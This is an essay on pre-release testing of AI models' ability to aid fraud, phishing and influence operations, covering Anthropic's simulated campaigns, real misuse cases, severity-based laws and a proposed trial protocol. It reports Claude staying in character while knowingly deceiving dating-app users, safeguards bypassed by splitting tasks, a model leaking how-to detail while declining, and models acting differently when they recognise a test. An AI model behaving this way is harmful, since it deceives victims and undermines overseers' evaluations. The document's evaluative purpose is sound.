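Anthropic handles the same kind of doubt differently for biological and chemical weapons. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model passes the lower of its two weapons thresholds, but it treats the model as if it does and applies the matching protections. More caution makes sense for weapons because the stakes are higher, but a developer could take a similar approach to manipulation. It could treat a model as Tier 2 once it scores near the top of the test, and remove that classification only if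 studies with people gave evidence against it. For manipulation, Anthropic instead chose to keep strengthening its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test.

The test also doesn't directly measure human oversight, even though the definition of Tier 2 includes a figure for it. A score of 29.5 measures how well the model did by itself, so it doesn't show how often a person would have had to step in to make the campaign work. Testers could estimate that by letting a human operator help whenever the model got stuck and recording how much of the work the human did.

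### What the released models do

In the first version of Anthropic's simulated campaign, fully trained models met close to 0% of the criteria because they generally refused from the start. Later releases have also refused. Safeguards, not a lack of ability, therefore stop the released models in these scenarios.

However, both scenarios openly break Anthropic's rules, so models can easily recognise and refuse them. A real propagandist could split the work into pieces that look harmless. Anthropic tests this separately, with simulated users who follow tactics written by its policy experts. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of such conversations about influence operations and Opus 4.7 in 94%. These rates are high but leave more room for misuse than the near-total refusals in the campaign test suggest.

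In one simulated campaign, the user asked for the parts one at a time and presented each as a separate technical question. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 refused the later requests because it recognised the earlier ones as parts of a campaign. In an election integrity test, a user kept asking Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining, but in doing so described how someone could put such a list together, which Anthropic recognised could itself make the task easier. A simple count of refusals could record that conversation as a success.

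Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks after Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, the helpful-only version ran the simulated campaign better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The finished model handled long conversations about influence operations less well than Opus 5 did.

Anthropic has continued to test in this area since then. The system card it published in November has a section on malicious influence campaigns, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card.

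### Could the same method work for fraud?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes real cases of both scams and influence operations, but the system cards discussed earlier have no capability test for scams comparable to the influence campaign test. Several of that test's features would suit a scam test. The campaign test measures ability without letting refusals hide it, and it covers weeks of simulated work. Anthropic has also published scores for successive models and rerun older models after changing the test. The UK institute's fraud evaluation used released models, so refusals could hide their ability, and it used fixed sequences of 12 prompts rather than weeks of simulated work.

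A simulated scam would also have a clearer measure of success, because testers can see whether the simulated victim sends money, whereas it is hard to tell whether a simulated voter has changed their mind. Testers could also measure each stage separately, as Anthropic did when it found that Opus 4.8 had improved at handling bans but not at writing. A new model that was better at replacing closed accounts would mainly concern messaging platforms, while one that was better at answering a victim's doubts about a payment would be a more urgent problem for banks.

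Such a test would need a human baseline, which Anthropic's test lacks. We don't know how experienced operators would do on the 32-point scale. On what the test measures, Mythos 5.1 would be well ahead of them if they scored around 20, but slightly behind if they usually scored 31. Fraud investigators or researchers who study scams, rather than criminals, could provide the baseline using the same simulated tools. A second group could do the task with the help of an older model, which would give some idea of how much uplift the new one provides.

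The helpful-only versions would also have to be about equally compliant. If an older version stops after a ban partly because it tends to refuse such tasks, and a newer one continues, the difference will look like an increase in ability. Testers could check for this by reading the runs that a model ended early and counting those in which it objected to the task.

The simulated victims would have to stay the same too, because the results depend heavily on how trusting they are. If a developer replaced the model playing the victims with a newer one, the scores could rise or fall even if the scammer hadn't changed. The developer would then have to rerun the older scammers against the new victims, as Anthropic reran Opus 4.8 on its redesigned test.

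Models may also behave differently because they realise the victims aren't real. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to measure the share of test conversations in which the model seems to recognise a test and lets that affect a substantive choice (discussed in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures come from a general audit of the models' behaviour, so the share in the campaign test could be quite different. According to cheema, Anthropic also gives little indication of how this awareness changes what the models do. In a simulated scam, a model might put in less effort because nobody is really paying, or more because it expects a grader to read the conversation.

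Even with all these improvements, the share of simulated victims who pay wouldn't predict how many real people would. A developer could use simulations to compare every new model cheaply, and occasionally test a few of the same models with volunteers to see whether those that do better in the simulation also influence people more.

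## Why do developers rarely track growth in everyday misuse?

Anthropic runs its influence campaign test on successive models, but the system cards discussed earlier contain no similar series for phishing or scams. Developers have only partly explained why. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have said that their frameworks are for severe harm, and they deal with most other misuse through usage policies, safeguards and account bans. Four other explanations are mostly inferences: that deceptive writing is too ordinary a skill to remove, that studies with people are too slow and expensive, that safeguards matter more than a model's ability, and that criminals can manage without new models. Each has some merit, but they mostly support running a smaller test rather than no test.

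### Frameworks and laws set thresholds by severity

Severity thresholds help developers direct their limited testing staff to the most serious risks. A model that might help somebody make a biological weapon deserves more of their time than one that writes slightly better phishing emails. If every small improvement at fraud could delay a release, developers would also have a reason not to look for such improvements. Severity was among the criteria OpenAI adopted when it stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025.

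The law reinforces this focus, most clearly in California. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new model. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight. Those crimes include "theft by false pretense", or getting property by lying, so the law could in principle cover fraud.

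Ordinary fraud would almost never qualify as a catastrophic risk under California's law. A fraudster who asks for an email, reads it and sends it is overseeing the model. A single incident would also have to cause $1 billion in losses, which would take about 25,000 victims at the average loss of about $40,000 in FBI complaints about AI-enabled fraud. The law excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from other sources, which probably rules out much of what a fraudster could copy from an old template. The law firm Goodwin reads the law the same way, and its *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with more immediate risks such as misinformation.

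The EU's approach is broader. Developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code lists four risks they must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed either at large numbers of people or at those who make high-stakes decisions.

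This describes influence operations well but scams only in part. Like the manipulation in the definition, a romance scam uses deception and personal details over many messages, and the victim doesn't know what is happening. But each scam has one target, who usually isn't a high-stakes decision-maker. A model that ran scams on millions of people at once might qualify.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
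|---|---|---|
| Relevant category | Harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risk |
| Size of harm | No figure, but the targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in losses, in one incident |
| A phishing email to one person | No | No |
| An automated scam network | Possibly | Only without meaningful human oversight, and at that scale |
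| A large election influence campaign | Probably | Not by itself |

The code also asks developers to look for risks beyond the four, and gives economic security as an example of what such risks could threaten. Any such risk must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Automated fraud might meet both conditions. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is harder to show for fraud because older models can write phishing emails too. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) considers the manipulation category too vague to capture the risks to elections. The vagueness also makes it easy for a developer to leave out fraud.

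Legal categories seem to influence what developers assess. In December 2025, Anthropic said its new compliance framework covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, it had added harmful manipulation to the list. SB 53 has no such category, so the EU code is more likely to explain the change, although Anthropic may have had reasons of its own.

The main weakness of severity thresholds is that they can miss a large harm made up of small ones. If 100,000 people each lost $20,000 in unrelated scams, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to California's threshold. The law also sets only a minimum, and developers can put the required information in a system card along with anything else they have measured. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of which models and companies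 the law covers, but this review does not include the definition of what counts as catastrophic.

### Usage policies and account bans

After a release, a developer's investigators can watch real criminals, which they can't do in tests with volunteers, and can act on what they see. Anthropic points out that a social media company usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI company may catch the operators while they are still planning. These advantages are the best argument for relying on usage policies and bans. Misuse reports published by OpenAI in February 2026 and Anthropic in September 2026 show how well that argument holds in practice.

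The fake dating apps mentioned earlier are Anthropic's main scam case. A studio in China built more than 20 of them and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Users paid for extra messages, believing everyone they met was human. For live video calls, the studio used real people it had recruited as gig workers. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in a single chat revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm while reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies, but by then at least 25,000 people had talked to the personas.

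Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm a criminal causes with AI than without it, and considers its speed, scale and depth. It describes this approach for hacking, but we can try applying it to the dating apps. Scale is the easiest to see. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. At one message a minute for ten hours a day, the studio would have needed about 280 workers to send that many. Claude could presumably also reply faster than they could. For a scam, depth might mean how much people came to trust the personas and how much they spent. Anthropic's account of the case doesn't include losses, and nobody ran the same apps with human staff, so we can't tell whether Claude was better at deceiving each person or just cheaper.

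The influence case is from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A ChatGPT user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI-written text. Judging the model by views would therefore give results that differ by a factor of more than 2,600 for posts from the same prompt. View counts also don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

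Cases like these are useful for finding out how criminals work, but they can't show how common misuse is. The number of cases that a company publishes is

N × m × d × s,

where N is the number of users, m is the share who misuse the model, d is the share of those whom the company detects, and s is the share of detected cases that it chooses to publish. Suppose a company publishes 10 scam cases one year and 20 the next. Misuse may have doubled, but the company may also have gained users, hired more investigators or decided to write about more of what they found. Outsiders see only the final number.

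Selecting which cases to report can even hide growth in everyday misuse. Anthropic says the cases in its reports "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. As a scam technique spreads, it stops being novel, so it may drop out of the reports just as it starts to do the most harm. The reports also mostly leave out misuse of other companies' models.

Published cases are an even worse guide to capability. Operators differ in skill and often combine several companies' models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse in Anthropic's report involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the cases don't show what the stronger Fable and Mythos models could do for a scammer. OpenAI considers its evidence too fragmentary to compare scams reliably. In one romance scam run from Cambodia, its main source on the victims' losses was what the scammers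 had typed into ChatGPT.

Bans don't always last either. A single person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. In a case involving research on viruses, a banned operator returned within days. Bans still slow criminals down and cost them money, but a developer can't assume that they will contain whatever misuse a new model makes possible.

A company could estimate the rate of misuse among its users by checking a random sample of conversations, though the sample would miss fraud that looks like ordinary work. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a meeting in July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests done before release. Anthropic has already combined the two for conventional weapons. Alongside its September cases, it developed new tests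 of how well models can locate people from fragments of information and design weapons such as drones that hit moving targets, but it didn't describe a similar test for scams.

### Persuasive writing is an ordinary skill

Writing a convincing phishing email takes mostly the same skills as writing any other convincing email. If a developer made its model worse at friendly but urgent requests for payment, the model would also get worse at reminding customers about unpaid invoices. Measuring a model's capability for fraud might therefore seem pointless, because the developer couldn't do much about a high score.

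Developers haven't publicly given this as their reason for leaving out fraud tests, but Anthropic makes a related argument about biology. The same research can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and skilled users can hide which one they want. Anthropic concludes that in such areas a filter can't block the harm without blocking some of the benefit, so it wants to reserve the most advanced biological abilities for vetted users. Vetting would be far less practical for email, which nearly everyone writes.

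However, Anthropic still measures its models' biological abilities, and developers measure hacking ability even though security teams need it. A high score is useful because developers can respond without removing the skill. For fraud, they could watch more closely for accounts that run thousands of similar conversations, or warn banks about the kinds of scam the new model is best at.

Some skills that matter for fraud are also much less ordinary than writing. Few honest jobs involve keeping up a false identity for months or persuading someone to ignore their bank's warning. A model could improve at these after its emails stopped improving, much as Claude Opus 4.8 got better at recovering from account suspensions but not at writing posts. The argument from ordinary skills is therefore fairly strong for single emails but weak for long scams.

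### Studies with people are slow, costly and ethically constrained

Developers release models much faster than researchers can usually study their effects on people. The EU code describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Claude Mythos 5.1. The studies also have to be large, because detecting a five-point rise in the share of people who switch sides would take about 3,000 people per model.

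Ethics limits what such a study can measure. Researchers can't take people's savings, and they would struggle to justify testing a romance scam on someone recently widowed, although scammers may look for such people. The closer a study gets to real fraud, the more it could harm participants. A developer might reasonably decide that a safe study would be too artificial to justify delaying a release.

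Cost is probably the smallest of these problems. At the $5 per person that Heiding and colleagues offered in their phishing trial, 6,000 participants would cost $30,000. California's rules for large developers apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so this would be less than 0.006% of such a company's revenue. Staff time would add to the cost, but hardly enough to make the study unaffordable.

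Time is a more serious constraint, but a developer doesn't have to study every model. It could use simulated targets for most releases and run a study with people once or twice a year. If it kept the older models, it could also finish a comparison after launch, which would be too late to change the release but would show whether the simulated tests were tracking real growth. For phishing, developers could work with employers that already send their staff fake phishing emails, as the university in Braunschweig did, so the study would add little deception. There is no equally routine way to test long scams on people, so developers will probably have to rely mostly on simulations for those.

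### Safeguards may matter more than ability

A capable model is of little use to a criminal if it refuses to help. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded from its fraud tests that safeguards, not capability, determine the risk of misuse, though its method couldn't separate the two well. If the conclusion is right, it makes sense for developers to focus on whether models refuse, since that is also what they can most easily change.

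The misuse cases show why refusals aren't enough. Some requests get past the safeguards, and the damage then depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic found an Iranian operator using Claude to build phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. In the dating apps, Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

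Suppose a new model helps with attempted scams half as often as the old one, but each scam it helps with earns twice as much. If criminals make the same number of attempts, they take as much money as before, but a system card that reported only refusals would show a large improvement.

Anthropic needs to know what its models can do to assess its biology safeguards. In one case, a researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because safeguards on the stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic estimated that the researcher had gained little, since neither model can do expert-level biology. Safeguards might similarly push a scammer from a strong model to a weak one. To tell how much that protected people, we would need to know how much worse the weak model was at scams.

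The EU code requires both kinds of evidence on the risks it covers. Developers must test how well their safeguards withstand attacks, and give evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if there is one.

### Criminals already have labour, templates and open models

Some operations continue with little disruption after a model refuses to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online that didn't seem to come from its models. The wider programme had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek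 and Qwen running on its own computers.

Scam compounds have alternatives to new models, including trafficked workers who cost less than automation. If criminals can already get everything a new model offers, measuring its ability to help with fraud won't protect anyone. OpenAI uses a version of this reasoning in its framework, which requires a tracked risk to be "net new". But the claim that new models add little to ordinary fraud is mostly an inference.

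The Takaichi case supports that inference less than it first seems to. The campaign went ahead but had almost no audience. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the user's report said platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The case shows that a large state operation could carry on without ChatGPT's planning help, but not how much a better model would have added.

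Smaller operators probably have more to gain. Without a large staff, the person in Bangladesh used a script and Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Anthropic says automation makes more targets worth hacking, and the expected-return formula implies the same for fraud.

The objection that criminals can already use free models also assumes that the new model isn't much better at scams than those are. This needs testing, and a developer can do it by giving its new model and the best open-weight model the same simulated scam. If the new model does no better, the developer has good evidence that releasing it won't add much to what criminals can already do. If it does much better, the existence of free alternatives offers little reassurance.

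### When is a smaller test enough?

Two of these arguments can justify skipping a measurement, but only for particular tasks. A developer can reasonably skip another test of whether single emails sound convincing, because persuasive writing is an ordinary skill that leading models already have. It can also stop testing a scam task once it finds that its model does no better than one anyone can download, because criminals could use that model instead. It would need to run this comparison at least once, and again for a stronger model.

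The limited severity of everyday misuse and the cost of human studies justify a lighter test. The EU code already has such a rule for the risks it covers. A developer can do less work on a new model if it scores no higher than an earlier, accepted model on quick tests of both general ability and the specific risk, with a wide enough margin for error. There must also be no other reason to think the new model is riskier. For fraud, a developer could run a cheap simulation on each release and pay for a study with people only if the score clearly rose.

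A developer could also run the simulation during development. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that evaluates AI models, schedules light tests at each doubling of effective compute and after each phase of post-training. Testing after post-training would help catch changes like the one that made a later version of GPT-4o much more persuasive. The template always includes harmful manipulation and lets developers add other risks, based partly on their potential for significant impact at scale. A developer could add fraud on that basis without claiming that any single scam is catastrophic.

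Safeguards matter, so developers have reason to test refusals thoroughly, but that doesn't justify skipping tests of the model's ability to produce phishing, scams and influence content. Usage policies and bans don't justify even lighter testing of that ability, because they take effect only after criminals have the model, and the misuse cases found through enforcement can't show how much more capable it is than the previous model.

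## What would a pre-release measurement have to include?

Most parts of a good test already exist, but in different places. Anthropic measures ability with helpful-only models, Google DeepMind has run large studies with people, and academic researchers have counted real clicks. The protocol below is a synthesis of such work and of several published proposals. As a whole it is untested, and its example figures and decision rules are only suggestions. A developer would take these steps:

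1. Write down the tasks, main outcomes and sample sizes before testing, along with the results that would change the release.
2. Prepare a helpful-only version and a release version of both the new model and the previous one.
3. Give every model the same tools, prompting effort and budget.
4. Recruit skilled people and collect non-AI tools for comparison.
5. Test single messages, long conversations and whole campaigns on simulated targets, in several languages.
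6. Record success, cost, human time, detection and refusal separately.
7. Repeat part of the test with people once or twice a year, or sooner if the simulated scores rise.
8. Publish the results, keep the old models and hold back some tasks for next time.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A pre-release measurement would need to test both the helpful-only version, to find out what the model can do, and the release version, to find out what a criminal could get from it. Testers should run the release version through the whole task rather than only count its refusals, because a model can agree to help and still do the job badly.

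*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to use AI or not. It recommends keeping the exact same model version throughout, since an update during the trial would change what it measures. Testers should keep the tools the same for the same reason.

Prompts are hard to standardise because a prompt refined on one model may suit the next less well. Heiding and colleagues, for example, revised their phishing prompt until it was more than 2,000 characters long. Testers who reused it could underestimate a new model, but if they improved the prompt only for that model, they would overestimate its progress. A reasonable compromise is to start every model with the same prompt and allow, say, 20 hours of tuning for each, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score.

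The budget should be a sum of money per attempt, because money is what limits a fraudster. If prices fall, a newer model can do more work for the same money, which is a real gain for criminals. A second run that gives the older and newer models the same amount of computing would show how much of the improvement came from lower prices.

For a fair comparison, skilled people should research each target, as the software does, and earn more when they succeed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that incentives can dramatically affect how well participants do.

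The group without AI would get phishing templates, mail-merge software and a search engine. To keep AI out of this group, testers could switch off the search engine's AI-generated answers and have participants work on site, since they could consult a chatbot at home.

### Messages, conversations and campaigns

A model can improve at long scams after its emails have stopped getting better, so the test has to cover both. For single messages, every model should write to the same people, who can be volunteers or invented. Heiding and colleagues invented 50 people with detailed profiles and had five models write to each, but used the emails only to test filters.

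The AI Security Institute's fraud tasks are a good starting point for testing conversations, but testers would need to add a victim and let the attacker react to what the model writes. For trials with people, they could build on the week-long chats that Gressel and colleagues ran.

Anthropic's simulation already covers influence campaigns. For phishing, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) describes a simulated email network in which some members become attackers. The other members can click links and open attachments, and three automatic detectors check the emails separately. Attackers can also send messages that make a colleague's phishing email more credible, which a test of single emails would miss. One weakness is that the recipients are instructed to watch for phishing, which real employees seldom have in mind.

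The measurement should include at least one language that earlier models wrote badly, because criminals may gain most there. The tasks should be adapted to each country, not just translated from English, since a fake message from a tax office has to match how that country's tax office works. Native speakers should write the human messages used for comparison, because comparing the model with people writing in a foreign language would overstate its ability.

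### Five outcomes to report separately

- **Success rate:** the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker wants, such as clicking a link or sending a simulated payment.
- **Cost per success:** total spending on computing, accounts and web domains, divided by the number of successes.
- **Human minutes per success:** the attacker's total working time, divided by the number of successes.
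- **Detection rate:** the share of messages, conversations or accounts that a fixed set of filters flags.
- **Refusal rate:** the share of attempts in which the model declines to help.

For influence campaigns, testers should measure actions, such as signing a petition, as well as changes of opinion, because the two don't reliably occur together.

A měasurement would need to report human time separately from other costs, because adding them together would force testers to assume one type of criminal's wage, and wages vary widely between criminals. In the 2024 phishing trial, checking and editing an AI-written email took about 2 minutes 41 seconds. At the 56% click rate, that comes to just under five minutes per click. Heiding and colleagues' US wage puts the value of that time at about $2.76, while the Russian wage they used for comparison puts it at 44 cents.

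Detection can reverse a ranking of models based on success alone. Suppose people click on 20% of the emails they receive from one model and 12% of those from another, but a filter blocks half of the first model's emails and a tenth of the second's. If the filter is equally likely to block convincing and unconvincing emails, the first model gets 10 clicks per 100 emails sent and the second gets almost 11.

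The filters and their instructions also have to stay the same from one test to the next. Heiding and colleagues found that language models caught more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. Testers should include about 1,000 legitimate emails, because the 18 in the 2024 test were too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

Refusals need a separate column because developers can change them after release, while users of an open-weight model can remove them.

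### How many people does a trial need?

For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the old and new models. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Old model | New model | People per group |
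|---|---|---|
| 54% | 74% | 87 |
| 54% | 60% | about 1,060 |
| 10% | 16% | about 490 |
| 10% | 11.1% | about 12,000 |

The 54% is the click rate for AI-written emails in the 2024 trial, which had only about 25 people in each group.

The number of participants a trial needs also depends on the starting rate. Increases from 54% to 60% and from 10% to 11.1% both mean about 11% more victims, but detecting the second takes more than ten times as many people. A realistic trial in a workplace with wary staff may therefore be unable to detect a moderate increase.

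The human comparison group can be smaller than the model's. At 34 minutes per email, writing 1,060 tailored emails by hand would take about 600 hours. Writing 200 would take about 113 hours, and the trial could still detect a gap of around 11 points between the human writers and a model tested on 1,060 recipients.

Developers also have to account for the number of comparisons they make. Three formats, five outcomes and four languages make 60 comparisons per release. Even if nothing had changed, about three would look significant at the 5% level (60 × 0.05). Choosing one or two main outcomes in advance avoids most of this problem.

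*Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which would raise the number of people needed from 1,060 to about 1,800. That rate makes sense for a public claim that one model is more dangerous than another. But 5% seems better for deciding whether to investigate further, because missing real growth could be worse than running an unnecessary follow-up.

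*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports make clear what an experiment could and couldn't detect. A developer that used 87 people per model and found no significant difference would then have to add that its experiment could easily have missed a ten-point rise.

### Simulated targets at every release, people less often

Trials with people are too slow to run before every release. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that the ethics review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months, while AI systems change rapidly. It suggests using large, rigorous human studies to develop tests that are easier to repeat. A developer could apply this to fraud by testing each release on simulated targets and regularly comparing their responses with those of people.

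Research on simulated people supports those checks. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows that different models can give substantially different answers when simulating people. *LLM Wardens* (2026), which compared human and simulated targets of manipulation, found that any single model predicted people's decisions badly, partly because it made nearly the same decision every time. Averaging over several models gave results closer to the human ones, though many differences remained.

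The choice of target can also change which model looks most persuasive. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared two targets, a plain language model and one that tracked a network of related beliefs and updated it after each message. When a deliberately naive persuader argued with them, the plain model moved 7.6 points towards the persuader's view, and the other target moved 6.9 points away from it. Leading models also ranked differently as persuaders depending on the target. This is a serious problem for comparing model generations, because a new model could appear to improve on one target and not on another.

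Moore and colleagues tracked people's beliefs throughout conversations with GPT-5. About half the people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. A simulation in which everyone shifted a little could match the average change and still be useless for predicting fraud, because it might contain nobody persuaded enough to pay. The simulated target with a belief network behaved more like a person than the plain model did, but that judgment came from another language model.

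In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how far 1,035 people's beliefs would shift after advice from a chatbot, which in some cases had a hidden agenda. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for at most a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. Scores on existing tests for manipulative language didn't track how much people's beliefs moved, so testers can't use them as a substitute for measuring how victims respond.

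Making simulated people seem more realistic may not improve estimates of how much a message changes people's answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models answer as 59,508 real participants in an experiment on climate messages in 62 countries. The models predicted people's answers about as well as standard statistical methods did, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about nine points, compared with about four for the statistical methods. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases.

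The errors were largest for behaviour. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action among real participants (0.11), but more strongly in one model's simulated answers (0.39). A simulated scam victim might similarly be too likely to pay once it "trusts" the scammer. Li and Ji used small, older models, so newer ones may do better. The accuracy of the estimated effects also varied considerably between countries, so a simulation that works for British victims would need separate checks for Indian ones.

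Developers should check whether the simulation reproduces the differences between models, not just whether its victims sound human. They could run the same four models on simulated targets and on people. A simulation that ranked models at random would put two in the right order half the time, but all four only once in 24 attempts on average. Developers should also compare the size of the differences. If simulated victims showed a 12-point improvement from one model to another and people showed a four-point improvement, testers would know to treat later simulated gains with caution.

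Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a way to combine the two kinds of data:

corrected rate = human rate − λ × (simulated rate for the same people − simulated rate for a larger group).

Researchers choose λ, the weight given to the simulation, to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose 12% of 300 volunteers fall for a test scam. The simulation predicts 20% for those volunteers and 23% for 10,000 other people from the same population. With λ = 0.5, the corrected rate is 12 − 0.5 × (20 − 23) = 13.5%. The estimate rises because the volunteers seem slightly harder to fool than the wider population. The simulation's general tendency to predict too many victims cancels out because it affects both simulated rates.

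So far, simulated decisions have only slightly reduced the number of people needed. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 people. Another study found gains of up to 14%, which would reduce the 1,060 people in the earlier example to about 930.

Simulations also tend to find effects that don't exist. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A rise in simulated scores is therefore a good reason to run a human trial, but a poor basis for estimating how many more people will lose money. Simulations can also miss real increases, so developers should run some human trials on a fixed schedule, even if simulated scores stay flat.

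### Keeping results comparable over time

The developer should store both versions of each old model, along with its prompts and tools. Where possible, it should use open-weight models as the simulated victims, because it can keep copies of them indefinitely, whereas another company could update or withdraw a model it hosts. When the victims become outdated, testers can run the last two scammer models against both the old and new victims.

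Real people may also grow more suspicious over time or hear about a particular scam in the news, so a new model's click rate can't be fairly compared with last year's. Every human trial therefore needs a group that gets messages from the previous model.

A developer can change the tasks gradually. With 100 tasks, it might replace 20 at each release and use the other 80 to compare the new model with the old one's published score. It would also run the old model on the 20 new tasks, so that the next comparison had a complete baseline. Once the best model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks, the replacements should be harder. Waiting longer risks scores close to the maximum, as on Anthropic's influence test, where Claude Mythos 5.1 came within a few points of it.

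Some scam tasks should stay secret, since models could see published ones during training. Hullman and colleagues warn of the same problem with published experiments. If a model saw them during training, its performance on them is a poor guide to new situations. An outside institute could keep a sealed set of tasks and release a few for each test. If a new model beat the old one on the published tasks but not on the sealed ones, the improvement probably came from training on the published tasks.

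### Consent, deception and publication

Testers could be more open than Heiding and colleagues were by asking people whether they agree to receive simulated scams at some point in the next three months. Telling them exactly when a fake phishing email will arrive would ruin the test. Even the general warning would probably make people more careful and lower every success rate, but a comparison between two models could still work because both would be tested on the same cautious people.

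An ethics committee independent of the product team should approve the plan and be able to stop the trial. The committee that oversaw the study by Akbulut and colleagues belongs to Google DeepMind, but independent academics chair it. Long conversations need the most care, because people can become attached to someone who doesn't exist. Testers should screen out people who are recently bereaved or in financial trouble, read the chats daily and end any that cause distress.

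Links should lead only to harmless pages. In the 2024 trial, each volunteer had a unique link that recorded the click and then opened a survey. If testers also want to know who would enter a password, the page can record that someone pressed the submit button and discard what they typed. For payments, testers can provide the money and let every participant keep it at the end.

The debriefing should leave participants better protected than they were before the study. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Heiding and colleagues taught their volunteers how to recognise phishing and reduce the amount of personal information about them online. After a scam conversation lasting weeks, a person should explain the deception directly to the participant and offer support.

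Testers should also collect as little personal data as possible. In the 2024 trial, only one institution handled information that could identify the volunteers. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used strangers' Instagram posts. Invented profiles would make such posts unnecessary, but only a real recipient can react to a message about their own life.

The details that let others repeat a test can also help criminals. The developer should publish the model versions, settings, sample sizes, margins of error, instructions to human participants and every result it planned to report. It should withhold effective prompts, ways around refusals and the most successful messages. Heiding and colleagues withheld their final prompt for security reasons. Outside evaluators could inspect the withheld material privately to check that the developer had treated both models fairly.

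### An example with two model generations

The figures below are invented. They assume an email trial with 1,060 people per model and smaller comparison groups, and a conversation test with 2,000 simulated victims per model. Success rates cover only messages that get past the filters, and the attacker loses nothing on refused attempts.

| Test and attacker | Success rate | Cost per success | Human minutes per success | Detected | Refused |
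|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: template, no AI | 12% | $0.08 | 0.8 | 45% | n/a |
| Email: skilled person | 56% | $0.02 | 61 | 4% | n/a |
| Email: old model, helpful-only | 54% | $0.09 | 1.9 | 5% | 1% |
| Email: new model, helpful-only | 55% | $0.09 | 1.8 | 5% | 1% |
| Conversation: skilled person | 22% | $5 | 1,500 | 15% | n/a |
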